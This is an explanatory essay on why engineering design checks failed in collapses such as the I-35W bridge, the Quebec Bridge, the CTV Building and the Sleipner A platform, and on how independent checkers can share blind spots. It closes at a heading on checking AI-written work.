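A check shows that each part of one version of a design can carry the load that reaches it. A later change can raise the load on a part, as at the Hyatt, or reduce what the part can carry, as at Citicorp. Either way, the old result is no longer evidence that the part is safe. The same applies when an AI system revises an approved plan while carrying it out. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. On the Hyatt drawings, the change was an extra nut and a shift of 102 millimetres, but it sent the load of an entire walkway through a beam that had not carried that load before.

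Rechecking the whole structure after every change would be safe but impractical, since a large project may have hundreds of changes and most are harmless. The engineer can usually start at the altered part, follow the load path in both directions until the forces match those in the checked version, and recheck everything in between. At the Hyatt, one calculation would have covered the fourth-floor connections, which were all alike. If the forces still differ after a few parts, the engineer should treat the design as new. The engineer should also ask whether the earlier analysis left out anything that the old version could tolerate but the new one cannot.

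The reviewer first has to find the change. The Missouri transport department's *106.16 Special Designs and Shop Drawings* asks producers of special designs, such as non-standard precast culverts, to point out what makes the designs non-standard, so that the reviewer doesn't have to hunt for the important areas. A similar note on the Hyatt drawings would have directed attention to one detail among 42 sheets. But whoever submits the drawings can only point out a change they know about, and the outside detailer believed the connection was already settled.

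British highway rules go further, because clause 2.48 of CG 300 makes the Approval in Principle invalid if there is any deviation from it, even during construction. The revised version must clearly mark every addition and deletion, and the designer and the checker must both sign it before it goes to the authority. The final certificates cite the Approval in Principle and any addenda by their dates of agreement, so a reader can tell which criteria the design and the check followed. If the document's three-year validity runs out before construction begins, the designer must review and resubmit it, even if the design hasn't changed.

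Clauses 2.61 to 2.64 cover changes during construction. The works examiner, who inspects the construction, must tell the authority about any amendment with structural implications. The amendment goes into an addendum, and the certificates must be revised to reflect it. If the erection method would leave stresses in the finished structure that differ from those the designer expected, this should also be recorded in an addendum or an additional certificate. The authority must accept these documents before erection begins.

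Under these rules, the Hyatt's second rod would have been much harder to approve. An Approval in Principle records criteria and methods, so it might not mention a particular connection, and changing the rods might not have invalidated it. But the designer's and checker's certificates would both have needed revision. A checker asked to sign again would have had a reason to look at the new detail, and approval by telephone alone would not have been enough.

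However, the rules for construction apply only to amendments with "structural implications", so the procedure starts only if somebody recognises those implications. The fabricator in Kansas City saw the change as an easier way to assemble a rod, and the engineers apparently did too. A simple precaution would be to treat any change in how load-bearing parts connect as structural until someone has calculated its effect. Someone other than the person who proposed the change should decide whether it is too small to check.

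## What other reasons have inquiries found for checks that failed?

More independent checks would probably have helped with two of the five structures in this section, the Quebec Bridge and the Hartford arena roof, because the engineers who had produced or approved each design also made the final judgment on whether it was sound. In Minneapolis, an outside checker could easily have skipped the same steel plates everyone else skipped. In Christchurch, a reviewer with no stake in the design questioned one of its weak points and then approved it. The Bangkok case is still in court.

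### The plates nobody calculated

The I-35W bridge carried a motorway over the Mississippi in Minneapolis. On 1 August 2007, after 40 years in service, its main span fell into the river, killing 13 people and injuring 145. Flat steel sheets called gusset plates connected the members of its steel truss at each joint. According to the NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008), 24 of these plates were half an inch thick and should have been about an inch.

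A gusset plate carries force along the top or bottom of the truss, from one horizontal member to the next. It must also resist shear, the sliding force created when one sloping member pushes on the plate while another pulls. In the unchecked preliminary sheets that survive, the designers, Sverdrup & Parcel, sized the plates only for the force along the truss. The plates that later failed were strong enough for that force, but the shear at those joints was more than twice what the design rules allowed for plates of that thickness. Neither the firm's successor nor the state could produce any checked calculations for the main plates, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had done the necessary ones. The firm knew how to do them, because it had calculated the shear correctly for the smaller floor trusses of the same bridge.

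Its checking procedure was careful. The checker marked corrections on the calculation sheets in blue pencil, the designer marked any disagreements in green, and the checker went through the sheets again. This works well for existing sheets, but no step required anyone to look for missing ones. As at the Hyatt, the person who drew the joints thought somebody else would do the calculations for them. He was a trainee engineer, and he told investigators he had assumed that someone more senior would finish sizing the plates, most likely the checker, who was the firm's expert on steel joints. The checker could not specifically recall working on the bridge, and believed from his timesheets that he had done only preliminary work on it.

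State and federal engineers reviewed parts of the design closely. The federal engineers objected to the rivet pattern at a typical joint, and the designers changed it, but nobody calculated whether the plate was thick enough. The rules required a stiffener wherever a plate's unsupported edge was longer than 48 times the plate's thickness. The plates that failed first had a ratio of 60 and no stiffener. The NTSB found that a stiffener would not have saved the bridge, but a reviewer who noticed through this quick check that one was missing would have had good reason to ask for the rest of the calculations.

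The state also had later chances to find the weakness. In 1979 and again in the 1990s, around the time of works that made the bridge heavier, it calculated how much load the bridge could carry. These load ratings left out the gusset plates, as did the national guidance and the common software, because engineers assumed that the plates were stronger than the members they joined. On the day of the collapse, a contractor had piled sand, gravel and equipment above the weak joints without asking permission. This added only 3 per cent to the bridge's weight but accounted for 11 per cent of the load in the critical diagonal member. After the collapse, the NTSB had the state run the analysis it might have used to decide a request for permission. According to that analysis, the bridge should have carried the load safely.

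Bowed plates at the critical joints were also a visible warning. Photographs from 1999 and 2003 show that some had bowed by nearly an inch. A state inspection engineer had reportedly noticed the bowing but believed it dated from construction, so no inspection report mentioned it and nobody analysed it.

The NTSB named the design error as the main cause, and listed the firm's quality control and the inadequate government review as contributing to it. The government reviewers were already independent of the designer. Hiring another firm might have helped, but its engineers could well have shared the belief that joints are stronger than members. In Miami, the outside reviewer knew that the connections needed checking and still left them out. The missing safeguard was a list of every load-bearing part with the calculation for each. Someone with no engineering training could have spotted a missing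 calculation in such a list. The NTSB recommended a national quality programme that would verify, among other things, that designers had done the appropriate calculations.

The lapse in Minneapolis was part of a wider problem. Ten of the 14 states the NTSB surveyed had reviewed and approved bridge designs that later proved deficient, nearly all of them within the previous ten years. The survey doesn't give an error rate because it did not count the sound designs. Most of the errors were found during construction, when repairs were still possible.

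### An engineer nobody could overrule

The Quebec Bridge collapsed into the St Lawrence during construction on 29 August 1907, killing 75 workers. The failure began in the lower chords, the members along the bottom of the truss, which were under heavy compression. Each chord consisted of several long steel plates side by side, joined by a lattice of light bars so that they would act as one. If the lattice is too weak, the plates can bend separately and buckle at a much lower load. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* reports that the official investigation blamed the lattice's design.

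The designer had also underestimated the weight of the bridge. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without requiring anyone to recalculate the weight. As in the floor beam example, the bending effect of a given weight per metre grows with the square of the span, so making the span an eighth longer increases the bending effect by about 27 per cent. The members must then be heavier, which adds more load. Cooper had also allowed unusually high stresses in the steel, which left less margin for error. The official inquiry considered the weight error serious enough to condemn the bridge even if the chords had been sound.

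Cooper was one of the best-known bridge engineers in North America and expected the Quebec Bridge to be the greatest achievement of his career. He supervised the work from New York, more than 800 kilometres away. According to Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse*, he insisted on full control and refused when others suggested a peer review, saying "this puts me in the position of a subordinate".

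In the summer of 1907, some compression members began to bow. Cooper and the Phoenix Bridge Company, which was building the bridge, first concluded that the members had arrived bent or that something had struck them during construction. Norman McLure, Cooper's inspector on site, found no sign of an impact and was convinced the bowing had started after installation. The bow in one member grew from 19 to 57 millimetres in two weeks, as Engineers Ireland recounts. Cooper ordered work to stop on 29 August, and the bridge fell that evening.

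Engineers in Quebec and Minneapolis both explained a bent member as old damage. In Quebec, a second measurement was enough to refute this, because the bend had tripled in two weeks and damage from handling would not have grown. The bowing in Minneapolis hardly changed between photographs taken in 1999 and 2003, so measuring it again would not have refuted the explanation. Only a calculation could have shown that the plates there were too thin.

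The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) included a separate study of the design by another engineer, C. C. Schneider. The commission found that Peter Szlapka of the Phoenix company had designed the defective chords and that Cooper had examined and officially approved them, as quoted in Structure magazine's *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*. According to the magazine's *Quebec Bridge Part 2*, the commission attributed the failure to the two men's errors of judgement, and said that neither a lack of common professional knowledge nor neglect of duty explained those errors. This suggests that hiring better-qualified or more diligent engineers would not have been enough. It does less to explain why Cooper's judgement was final, for which those who accepted his terms were partly responsible.

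An outside check would very likely have caught the weight error. Any competent engineer who added up the steel on the drawings would have found that the total exceeded the assumed weight. It is less certain that a check would have caught the problem with the lattice, because engineers in 1907 knew little about how such large built-up members fail. The reviewer would also have needed the power to stop fabrication over Cooper's objections, and Cooper's clients seem unlikely to have given that power to someone less famous than him.

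### A roof that sagged twice as much as predicted

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under snow in the early hours of 18 January 1978. It was a space frame, a three-dimensional lattice of steel bars, and measured about 90 by 110 metres. The arena was empty, but about 5,000 people had been watching basketball there six hours earlier.

Martin and Delatte's *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* reports that the engineers had proposed an innovative design to save money and relied on an extensive computer analysis. During construction in 1972 and 1973, the inspection agency told the engineers that the roof was sagging too much. The measured deflection was twice what the computer analysis had predicted, according to a case study from UNC Charlotte.

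A frame working normally sags in proportion to its load and in inverse proportion to its stiffness. If it sags twice as far as expected, the load may be double the assumed value, or the frame may be half as stiff as in the model. Either way, the calculation is badly wrong. Measuring the sag is a powerful check because the measurement does not depend on any engineer's model or judgement.

The designers of the Hartford stadium roof trusted the analysis over the measurement. Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* reports that when members of the public later complained that the roof was visibly sagging, the city raised this with the designers, who again defended their design. An ethics column from ASCE (2020) describes warning signs and missed opportunities over a long period.

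The city appointed a three-member panel, which hired the engineering firm Lev Zetlin Associates to find the cause of the collapse. The firm concluded that the roof had essentially begun to fail as soon as it was complete. The snow that night was the heaviest since construction but only half the design load. The usual explanation is that bars in the top of the frame had less bracing against buckling than the designers assumed. A slender bar's resistance to buckling falls with the square of its unbraced length, so a bar with a brace missing at its middle may have only a quarter of the expected strength. Loomis, Loomis and colleagues argued instead that the bars, which were cross-shaped in section, had failed mainly by twisting. Their analysis also fitted the deflections during construction. On either account, bars were buckling in a way the designers had not predicted. A buckling bar sheds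 load on to its neighbours, which would explain the extra sag.

An outside engineer would probably have helped here, because the city put its question to the designers, who had the most to lose if the answer was yes. But the inspection agency was already separate from the designers and had found the problem. It could report the deflection, but nobody was obliged to investigate. If the parties had agreed beforehand to stop work when a sag was, say, 25 per cent more than predicted, and not to resume until someone outside the design team had explained it, the designers could not have settled the question by restating their confidence.

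### A reviewer who questioned the design and then signed

The CTV Building in Christchurch, New Zealand, collapsed in an earthquake on 22 February 2011, killing 115 people. A council engineer had questioned one of its weak points 25 years earlier. The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission's *Canterbury Television Building (CTV)* explains how the building got its permit anyway.

The designer, David Harding, had never designed a building like this one and had spent the previous five years in civil engineering at a district council. The commission concluded that he was working beyond his competence. His employer, Alan Reay, did not review the drawings or calculations before they went to the city council, and told the commission he had relied on the council's review. Several other engineers testified that their firms always reviewed designs internally in some form. The design was therefore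 checked only by the council, whose review should have been a backup.

In an earthquake, a building's floors push sideways on its shear walls, the stiff walls that carry this force to the ground. The CTV Building's main group of shear walls stood at the north end, largely outside the floor area, so the floors needed strong ties to it. Graeme Tapper, the council's deputy buildings engineer, received the structural drawings on 26 August 1986. The next day he wrote to Reay's firm, asking for the supporting calculations and listing points on 13 drawings, including the "floor connection to shear wall system". The firm delivered amended drawings on about 5 September, and Tapper signed off the structure on 10 September. The commission thought it unlikely that the firm had changed the connection much after Tapper's letter, and found that the final connection did not comply with the council's bylaw.

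Tapper and his superior, Bryan Bluck, had both died before the earthquake, so the evidence about why Tapper signed is partly hearsay. Peter Nichols, a former council engineer, recalled meeting Bluck outside the unfinished building and hearing him say that he had had misgivings about the design but that Reay had convinced him they were unfounded. Tapper's widow recalled that her husband had not wanted to approve the building and was under "huge pressure" from Bluck. Reay could not recall any involvement in the permit.

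The commission found both witnesses reliable. It concluded that Reay had convinced Bluck, and that Tapper either came to agree or, more likely, was instructed to sign. It made no finding on whether Bluck had put pressure on Tapper. The commission reached these conclusions on the balance of probabilities, about private conversations from a quarter of a century earlier, though the letter and the dates are in the council's files.

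Bluck generally relied on a qualified designer's assurance that a design met the standard. This was understandable. Nichols said that council engineers had between a few hours and a few days to check a large project, and no computers. But the assurance about the CTV Building was worth very little. Reay said that he had not seen the structural drawings until January 1990, and the commission found it difficult to understand how he could have given any proper assurance about them. It concluded that the council should not have issued the permit.

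Tapper was as independent as a reviewer could reasonably be, but he lacked the power to hold up the permit once his superior, Bluck, was satisfied. Under the British highway rules, a dispute between designer and checker goes to the approval authority, but Tapper already worked for the authority. A better safeguard would have been a rule that only a written calculation could settle a structural question. To overrule Tapper on the floor connection, Bluck would then have needed a calculation comparing the force the floor could deliver with the strength of the ties.

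Even so, correcting the connection might not have saved the building. Engineers later added steel bars to strengthen the connection on some floors, but the building still collapsed. It had several other defects, and the commission accepted that the council's reviewer could not reasonably have found all of them. A refusal in 1986 would have helped most if it had made Reay's firm review the whole design.

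### Signatures in dispute

A 30-storey tower being built in Bangkok as the new headquarters of Thailand's State Audit Office collapsed during an earthquake on 28 March 2025. The collapse killed 95 people, according to CVU's *Report released on Bangkok building collapse identifies structural failures* (2026). No other high-rise in the city collapsed.

A year later, the audit office published a progress report, which The Nation summarises in *SAO releases one-year report on building collapse, cites four main causes* (2026). The collapse began on the first four floors, where the shear walls failed, and the office reported faults in the drawings, the concrete and the steel. The office was the building's client, so it has an interest in blaming the designers and builders instead of its own supervision. But its report draws on inspections by Thai engineering institutions, which makes the technical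 findings more credible.

Press accounts also describe changes to the design. Fulcrum's *Thai State Audit Office has only itself to blame for tragic collapse* reports nine, including a thinner core wall around the lifts. A wall cut from 30 to 25 centimetres loses a sixth of its cross-section, and roughly a sixth of its shear resistance if nothing else changes. The construction supervisor named on the change documents told police he had not been involved and someone had forged his signature.

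| Subject | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Construction drawings | They did not comply with the law, and the design was weaker than regulations required | Finding in the audit office's report |
| Concrete in the shear walls | Samples were below the specified standard | Finding in the same report, which defendants dispute |
| Steel between the link beams and the shear walls | It did not extend far enough into the wall | Finding in the same report |
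| Core wall | Its thickness went from 30 to 25 centimetres | Press account of the investigation, and not one of the report's four causes |
| Supervisor's signature on the changes | Someone forged it | Allegation in a police complaint |

The courts have not yet decided who was responsible. Prosecutors have indicted 23 defendants, according to The Nation's *Probe finds substandard concrete and illegal design*. In July 2026, two of the defendants, both large companies, asked the court to send concrete to Switzerland for new tests, the Thai news site Post Today reported. In November, a court convicted a Chinese executive and several Thai shareholders of illegally operating a business, according to ABC News' *A Chinese executive is convicted* (2026). It did not convict them of any offence over the design or its certification. On 27 November, Bangkokbiznews reported that prosecutors were still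 calling witnesses about the collapse.

The building's design already required more than one check. Khaosod English's *Luxury Redesign Under Scrutiny in Fatal Bangkok Building Collapse* (2025) reports that a senior engineer had to endorse any structural change. The audit office's rules also required a supervising engineer from a separate joint venture to validate the design before it went to the contractors. If the supervisor's complaint is true, at least one of these checks may never have taken place, and requiring another firm's approval might only have led to another forged signature. If it is false, an engineer approved the changes and then disowned them. In either case, the client could have learned a lot by telephoning the named engineer and asking for the calculations behind each change, since a set of calculations that matches the drawings is much harder to forge than a signature.

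## When do a designer and an independent checker make the same mistake?

A designer and an independent checker can make the same mistake when both rely on the same faulty source, such as a rule in a code, a way of modelling a joint, a computer program or something they learned as students. In Minneapolis and Miami, nobody had done the calculation that mattered. People outside the design team did examine the ferry walkway that fell at Ramsgate in 1994 and parts of the design of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform whose base sank in 1991, but they missed the errors that caused the failures. Some British buildings may contain a similar error, because design standards do not explicitly cover transfer slabs, the thick floors that support their upper columns.

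### Seven kinds of independence

A check can be independent in at least seven ways, and most checks have only some of them.

| What is separate | What this guards against | A check that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Designers repeating their own assumptions | A designer who rechecks a beam and again assumes rigid ends |
| Organisation | Office habits and pressure from a shared manager | A British category 2 check by another team in the designer's firm |
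| Pay | Reluctance to upset whoever awards the work | The Miami review, which the designer commissioned |
| Method | A plausible procedure with an error in it | The outside review of the guyed mast's spreadsheet |
| Software | Faults and default settings in one program | A check for a client who insists on the designer's program |
| Data | Wrong loads or ground conditions | A British category 3 check, in which both sides work from the Approval in Principle |
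| Training | Gaps in what the whole profession knows | Any check of a box girder that relied on the codes of the 1960s |

In the Miami review, a separate firm checked the design using separate software, but the designer paid that firm. In the traditional German arrangement, the designer does not pay the checking engineer, but their methods are not fully separate because the checking engineer reads the designer's calculations.

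Rules tend to specify whatever is easy to verify, such as whether the designer and checker work for separate firms, which anyone can tell from a letterhead. Somebody would have to read both sets of calculations to find out whether the checker used a different method, and British highway authorities do not do this. It is even harder to ensure that the designer and checker were trained differently. Britain requires both team leaders to be chartered engineers or the equivalent, which keeps out incompetent checkers but also means that both leaders probably learned from similar textbooks.

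### The Ramsgate walkway

A ferry passenger walkway at Ramsgate, in Kent, collapsed on 14 September 1994, four months after it was installed. People boarding a ship fell about nine metres. Six died and seven were seriously injured. Two Swedish companies had designed and built the walkway, and Lloyd's Register of Shipping, which certifies ships and marine equipment, had given it a safety certificate. Chapman (1998), in *Collapse of the Ramsgate Walkway*, attributes the collapse to "similar conceptual misunderstandings" by the designers and the independent checkers.

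The walkway stood on sliding feet so that it could move with the wind, tide and waves. At the trial, the prosecution said that the walkway was too rigid and the feet too small for their loads, as The Independent's *Ferry walkway disaster blamed on inept design* (1997) reported. The two faults are probably connected, because when the surface beneath a rigid walkway moves, two diagonally opposite feet can end up carrying nearly all the weight, like the legs of a stiff table on an uneven floor. A designer who assumes that each of the four feet carries a quarter of the load may therefore be wrong by a factor of two. A more flexible walkway would twist slightly and keep all four feet in contact. The prosecution also blamed poor welding, but only for hastening the collapse.

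Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed a wrong share, and a checker using a separate model could still have independently made the same misunderstanding.

The court's findings were more serious than "misunderstandings". Streeter (1997), in *pounds 1.7m fines after ferry walkway tragedy*, reports that the judge found "gross errors" in the design and gross negligence by employees of Lloyd's Register, which had pleaded guilty and was fined £500,000. If the negligence was gross, many other engineers would probably have recognised the error, and another outside checker might well have caught it. Ramsgate is therefore better evidence that two firms can miss the same error than that the whole profession would have missed it. The port was also convicted, although it had relied on specialists for both the design and the certificate.

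### The Sleipner A platform

On 23 August 1991, builders were lowering the floating concrete base of the Sleipner A platform in a fjord near Stavanger, to prepare for floating the deck over it. That next stage would put the walls under more pressure than they would ever meet at sea. A wall cracked, water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank in 18 minutes. Everyone on board escaped. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

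The base was a cluster of 24 tall concrete cells. Where three cells met, their walls enclosed a small triangular space, called a tricell, open to the sea at the top. Seawater in the tricell pushed on the walls, and each wall had to carry this load to its two ends as shear, much as a floor beam carries its load to its columns.

The design team calculated the shear with a finite element model that divided the concrete at the tricells into a few distorted blocks. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) found that the model understated the shear by about 43 per cent, and an extract from a report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, gives 47 per cent. The true force was therefore nearly twice the calculated one. *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (Barry, 2013), a student paper, explains part of the error. The program gave one stress for each block, and the team fitted a curve through these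 values to estimate the stress at the ends of the wall. Under even pressure, shear rises in a straight line towards the ends, so a curve can give too low a figure there.

The rules for calculating strength were also wrong for this wall. Collins and colleagues compared the water depth at which the wall was predicted to fail with the depth at which it actually failed.

| Tricell wall | Depth of water (metres) |
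|---|---|
| Required before failure (70 metres, with a safety factor of 1.5) | 105 |
| Predicted under the Norwegian code of 1977 | 120 |
| Predicted after the loss by a University of Toronto program | 62 |
| Estimated at the actual failure | 65 |

The code's prediction of 120 metres seems to allow for the true shear already. If it does, a checker with a perfect model of the forces would still have approved the wall, because the code overestimated how much the compression in the wall would help it resist shear. The code drew on American rules, so a checker from the United States might have made the same mistake.

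Norwegian regulations required an outside engineering consultant to take part in quality assurance, and the client, Statoil, hired Veritec. Veritec's staff, organisation and pay were separate from the designer's. It had done the corresponding analysis for earlier platforms, using its own software. But its contract didn't call for a complete verification. Statoil chose which documents Veritec would review and issued a work order for each.

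Veritec noticed a weakness in the design team's method and raised a concern about long, narrow blocks in the model. The team asked two consultants to look into it, but they worked from the team's own references, including the standards that had produced the weakness. According to Wackers, the blocks at the tricells were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees, and the team's handbook accepted up to 45. Similar blocks had passed review on an earlier platform, though in a different part of it. The team corrected some blocks but left those at the tricells, and neither Veritec nor Statoil objected in later reviews.

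A professor told Wackers that any second-year engineering student with a slide rule would have seen that the results could not be right. Wackers argues instead that the team broke no clear rule, made reasonable judgements, and committed an "error" only in hindsight. On the size of the shear force, the professor has the better case. At a depth of 65 metres, seawater exerts about 650 kilonewtons on each square metre. If a wall's supports are, for illustration, four metres apart, each metre of its height carries 2,600 kilonewtons. By symmetry, each end must take half of that, 1,300 kilonewtons, however stiff the corners are. A model that understated this force by 43 per cent would give about 740 kilonewtons.

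Finding the right place to do this calculation was harder. The engineers had to consider several thousand locations under several hundred load combinations. They used software to select the critical locations for hand checks, and because of the two errors it missed the ends of the tricell walls. But an earlier platform, Statfjord A, had cracked at its tricell corners during construction in the 1970s, so the engineers had good reason to check there regardless of the software's results.

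### Floors that the standards do not explicitly cover

In many blocks of flats, the upper columns do not line up with the lower ones because a shop or car park below needs wider spaces. A transfer slab is a thick, flat concrete floor that carries the load sideways from the upper columns to the lower ones. Builders in Britain have used transfer slabs for more than 25 years.

A column can punch through a slab much as a pencil punches through card. To check for this, engineers draw a line, called a control perimeter, around the column. They divide the column's load by the length of the line multiplied by the depth of the slab, and compare the result with the stress the slab can resist. In an ordinary floor the load reaches the column from all sides, so the average stress is a reasonable estimate of the stress along the line. The Eurocode adds an allowance for unevenness, typically 15 per cent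 for a column away from the edge of the building.

In a transfer slab, much of the load may come from one upper column close to the lower one, and that load crosses the short strip of concrete between them. If half the load crosses the quarter of the perimeter that faces the upper column, the stress there is twice the average, far more than a 15 per cent allowance can cover. Punching can also happen with little warning.

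An engineer whose firm does peer reviews told CROSS, the confidential safety scheme, that designers had modelled transfer slabs on a computer and then put the column forces into spreadsheets intended only for evenly loaded floors. A checker who used the same kind of spreadsheet would have agreed with them. The load itself can be wrong too. The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) warns in *Design and assessment of reinforced concrete Transfer Slabs* (2026) that three-dimensional models of a building may understate the load on the slab. One likely reason is that such a model can let the stiff storeys above bridge over a sagging slab and pass load to other columns. In reality, builders add the storeys one at a time, so the lower ones rest on the slab before the upper ones are there to help carry the load. As at Sleipner, the calculated demand can be too low while the calculated capacity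 is too high.

IStructE's *punching shear and transfer slabs* (2025) states that design standards do not explicitly cover transfer slabs and that engineers' approach has been inconsistent as a result. CROSS quotes the institution's guidance that "engineers have adopted different methods". This is weaker evidence than Fröderberg's measured spread of column loads, but methods that treat the load so differently would probably disagree about many slabs. Such disagreement can be useful, since the error came to light when one firm reviewed the work of others.

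The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) published guidance on designing new transfer slabs in November 2024. The guidance covers buildings of up to 15 storeys, and its methods for punching shear differ significantly from those for ordinary flat slabs, according to IStructE's *Critical structural safety guidance issued* (2024). The right method depends on the clear gap between the upper and lower columns, measured as a multiple of the slab depth.

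| Gap between the columns | Method |
|---|---|
| More than 4 slab depths | Check each column separately |
| 1.5 to 4 slab depths | Draw smaller perimeters that do not overlap, and use the peak shear where they come closest |
| 0 to 1.5 slab depths | Treat the concrete and steel as a small truss (beyond the scope of the guidance) |
| Columns partly overlap in plan | Analyse the direct path through the overlap (beyond the scope of the guidance) |

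For gaps of 1.5 to 4 depths, the guidance limits the length over which an engineer may average the peak, because averaging over too great a length would hide the concentration of load again.

On 19 December 2025, England's Building Safety Regulator wrote to building owners that the new guidance also raised questions about the methods used to design existing buildings (*Potential risks from transfer slabs in buildings*, 2025). The regulator advised owners to find out whether they had a transfer slab and to seek professional advice if they saw cracking or had other specific concerns. It added that having such a slab was not in itself a reason to move residents out.

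The Building Safety Regulator's later guide, *Transfer slabs in buildings*, says most transfer slabs are likely to be adequate. It records no collapse in Britain from this cause, but a small number of buildings have shown local distress and needed urgent work. Residents had to leave buildings at the Stratford Halo development in east London after inspections found evidence of overstress. IStructE's *Design and assessment of reinforced concrete Transfer Slabs, July 2026* (2026) describes the evacuation as a precaution. The lack of collapses is only partly reassuring, because the third-floor walkway at the Hyatt also stood with about half the capacity it should have had.

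Under the assessment advice of July 2026, an engineer first collects facts that are easy to obtain, such as the number of storeys, the column spacing and the slab thickness, and then compares the thickness with what the new guidance would suggest. A slab with more than 90 per cent of the suggested thickness is green, 70 to 90 is amber, 50 to 70 is red, and anything below 50 is critical. For a slab beneath eight storeys whose columns are not close together, a rough sizing rule gives 875 millimetres, so an existing slab of 700 millimetres has 80 per cent of that and is amber. The engineer then needs drawings to find out whether the slab contains shear links, steel bars that tie its top to its bottom, because a physical inspection may not reveal them. The outcome can range from no further action to propping the slab or moving people out. Full guidance on assessing existing slabs is due in spring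 or summer 2027.

### Programs that failed together

Software researchers have tested whether people who work separately make different mistakes. They wanted to know whether a computer could run several versions of a program, written by different people, and take a majority vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version ran on a million test cases.

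Each version was very reliable, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, more than one version would have failed in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in a couple of them eight versions failed together. Some programmers had taken the same reasonable-looking shortcut, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically correct but can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds numbers.

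Supporters of the voting method objected that the students had not followed the careful development process it requires, and that the problem was too small to represent real software. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had not claimed that extra versions were useless. A better process may well remove many shared errors, but it would probably remove the easy ones first, and it would not make the remaining failures independent.

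The experiment concerned programs doing the same job, whereas a checker only has to judge somebody else's result. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, show that the same difficulty affects programs that check other programs. For each task, let *f* be the chance that the first program gets it wrong and *c* the chance that the checker would catch the error. Across all tasks, the chance of an undetected error is

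average *f* × (1 − average *c*) − covariance of *f* and *c*.

When the checker is weakest on the tasks that the first program most often gets wrong, the covariance is negative and more errors escape than the average rates would imply. Suppose half of a structure's joints are ordinary and half unusual. Designers get 1 per cent of the ordinary joints wrong and 9 per cent of the unusual ones, while checkers catch 90 per cent of the errors in ordinary joints and 50 per cent in unusual ones. Averaged over the two kinds of joint, the error rate is 5 per cent and the catch rate is 70 per cent, which would leave undetected errors in 1.5 per cent of joints. The true figure is 2.3 per cent, and nearly all of these joints are unusual.

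A checker's efficiency therefore also depends on whose work it checks. Popov and Strigini point out that correcting a fault in the program being checked can make undetected failures more likely, if the checker used to catch that fault and the correction introduces one that it misses.

### Errors that no checker can see

If two checks miss errors independently and each finds 70 per cent of them, together they leave 9 per cent. Suppose instead that no checker can find 20 per cent of the errors, because all of them trust the same faulty rule, and that each check independently finds 87.5 per cent of the rest. One check still finds 70 per cent of the total (0.875 × 80). After *k* checks, the share left is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125*ᵏ*, so two checks leave about 21 per cent.

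| Number of checks | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if 20% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 3% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 1% | 20.0% |

The second check removes less than half as many errors as the formula predicts, and the third removes almost none. At least 20 per cent of the errors remain however many checks of this kind are added. The 20 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the share of errors in real designs that these checks cannot detect, and it cannot be worked out from the result of a single check.

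Comparing two checkers' lists would not reveal it either. If a design contains 100 errors and each checker finds 70, with about 61 on both lists, the method biologists use to estimate fish populations would give a total of 80 errors, with each checker finding 87.5 per cent of them. The client would conclude that the checkers had missed about one error, when they had missed about 21.

A weaker check of a different kind can remove many more of the remaining errors than another of the same kind. If the third check found only half of all errors, but was as likely to find those invisible to the earlier checks as any others, it would cut the remaining errors from 21 per cent to about 11. A third check of the original kind would leave 20 per cent.

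### Ways to reduce shared blind spots

The most direct remedy is to choose a checking method that differs from the designer's. After the Sleipner loss, SINTEF recalculated the shear with other software and obtained much higher figures. But changing the software does not help if the engineer makes the same modelling choice in both programs. CROSS's *Unconservative design of flat slab* describes a transfer slab that was under-designed, and built, after designers modelled the blockwork wall standing on it as concrete. A concrete wall can span like a deep beam and relieve the slab below, but blockwork cannot be relied on to do so. A checker who added up the weight of the wall and the floors above, and compared the total with the load on the slab in the model, would have had a good chance of noticing that some load was missing.

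Hand calculation from first principles works well for forces, because a structure's loads and support reactions must balance whatever the software shows. Sleipner's replacement is the best example. The owners were losing perhaps $1 million a day, and correcting the computer routines would have taken too long, so engineers designed the new base with the slide-rule methods of 20 years earlier. By the time the new computer results arrived, the design was finished and most of the base was built. Collins and colleagues recommend always doing such calculations, both to check the computer and to understand the design. Ivar (1997) also recommends teaching more basic structural mechanics and having commercial software warn users when a model risks serious error.

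Hand calculation is less help with strength. An engineer can find the shear in a concrete wall by balancing forces, but only tests can show how much shear the concrete can take. An engineer who looks that figure up in a code depends on whoever interpreted the tests. Norwegian Contractors, which built the platform, commissioned tests of eight full-scale sections, and these confirmed the cause of the failure, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). For the replacement, engineers ran full-scale tests before each new stage of loading. Few clients can afford this, and a test is informative only if someone picks the right part and loads it realistically. Measuring a finished structure is much cheaper, and at Hartford it was enough to show that the model was wrong.

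Pooled failure reports help fill gaps in a whole profession's knowledge, because other firms can learn from what one firm discovers. The report on transfer slabs came from a firm that had seen the same misuse of spreadsheets in several designs, which suggested a common misunderstanding rather than one careless designer. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Linkspans and walkways*, the construction research body CIRIA published practical advice on ship-to-shore walkways after Ramsgate. Wackers goes further and suggests that successful firms send people to look for standards unlike their own, because colleagues who work closely together come to accept the same things as normal.

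Published guidance can also spread an error. CROSS's *Potential misapplication of shear enhancement in crane base design guidance* (2026) concerns a worked example that may use a strength rule where it does not apply. If so, a designer and a checker who both followed the example would overestimate the strength of the same crane base, even if they worked for different firms and never spoke.

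## How is AI-written work checked now, and how well?

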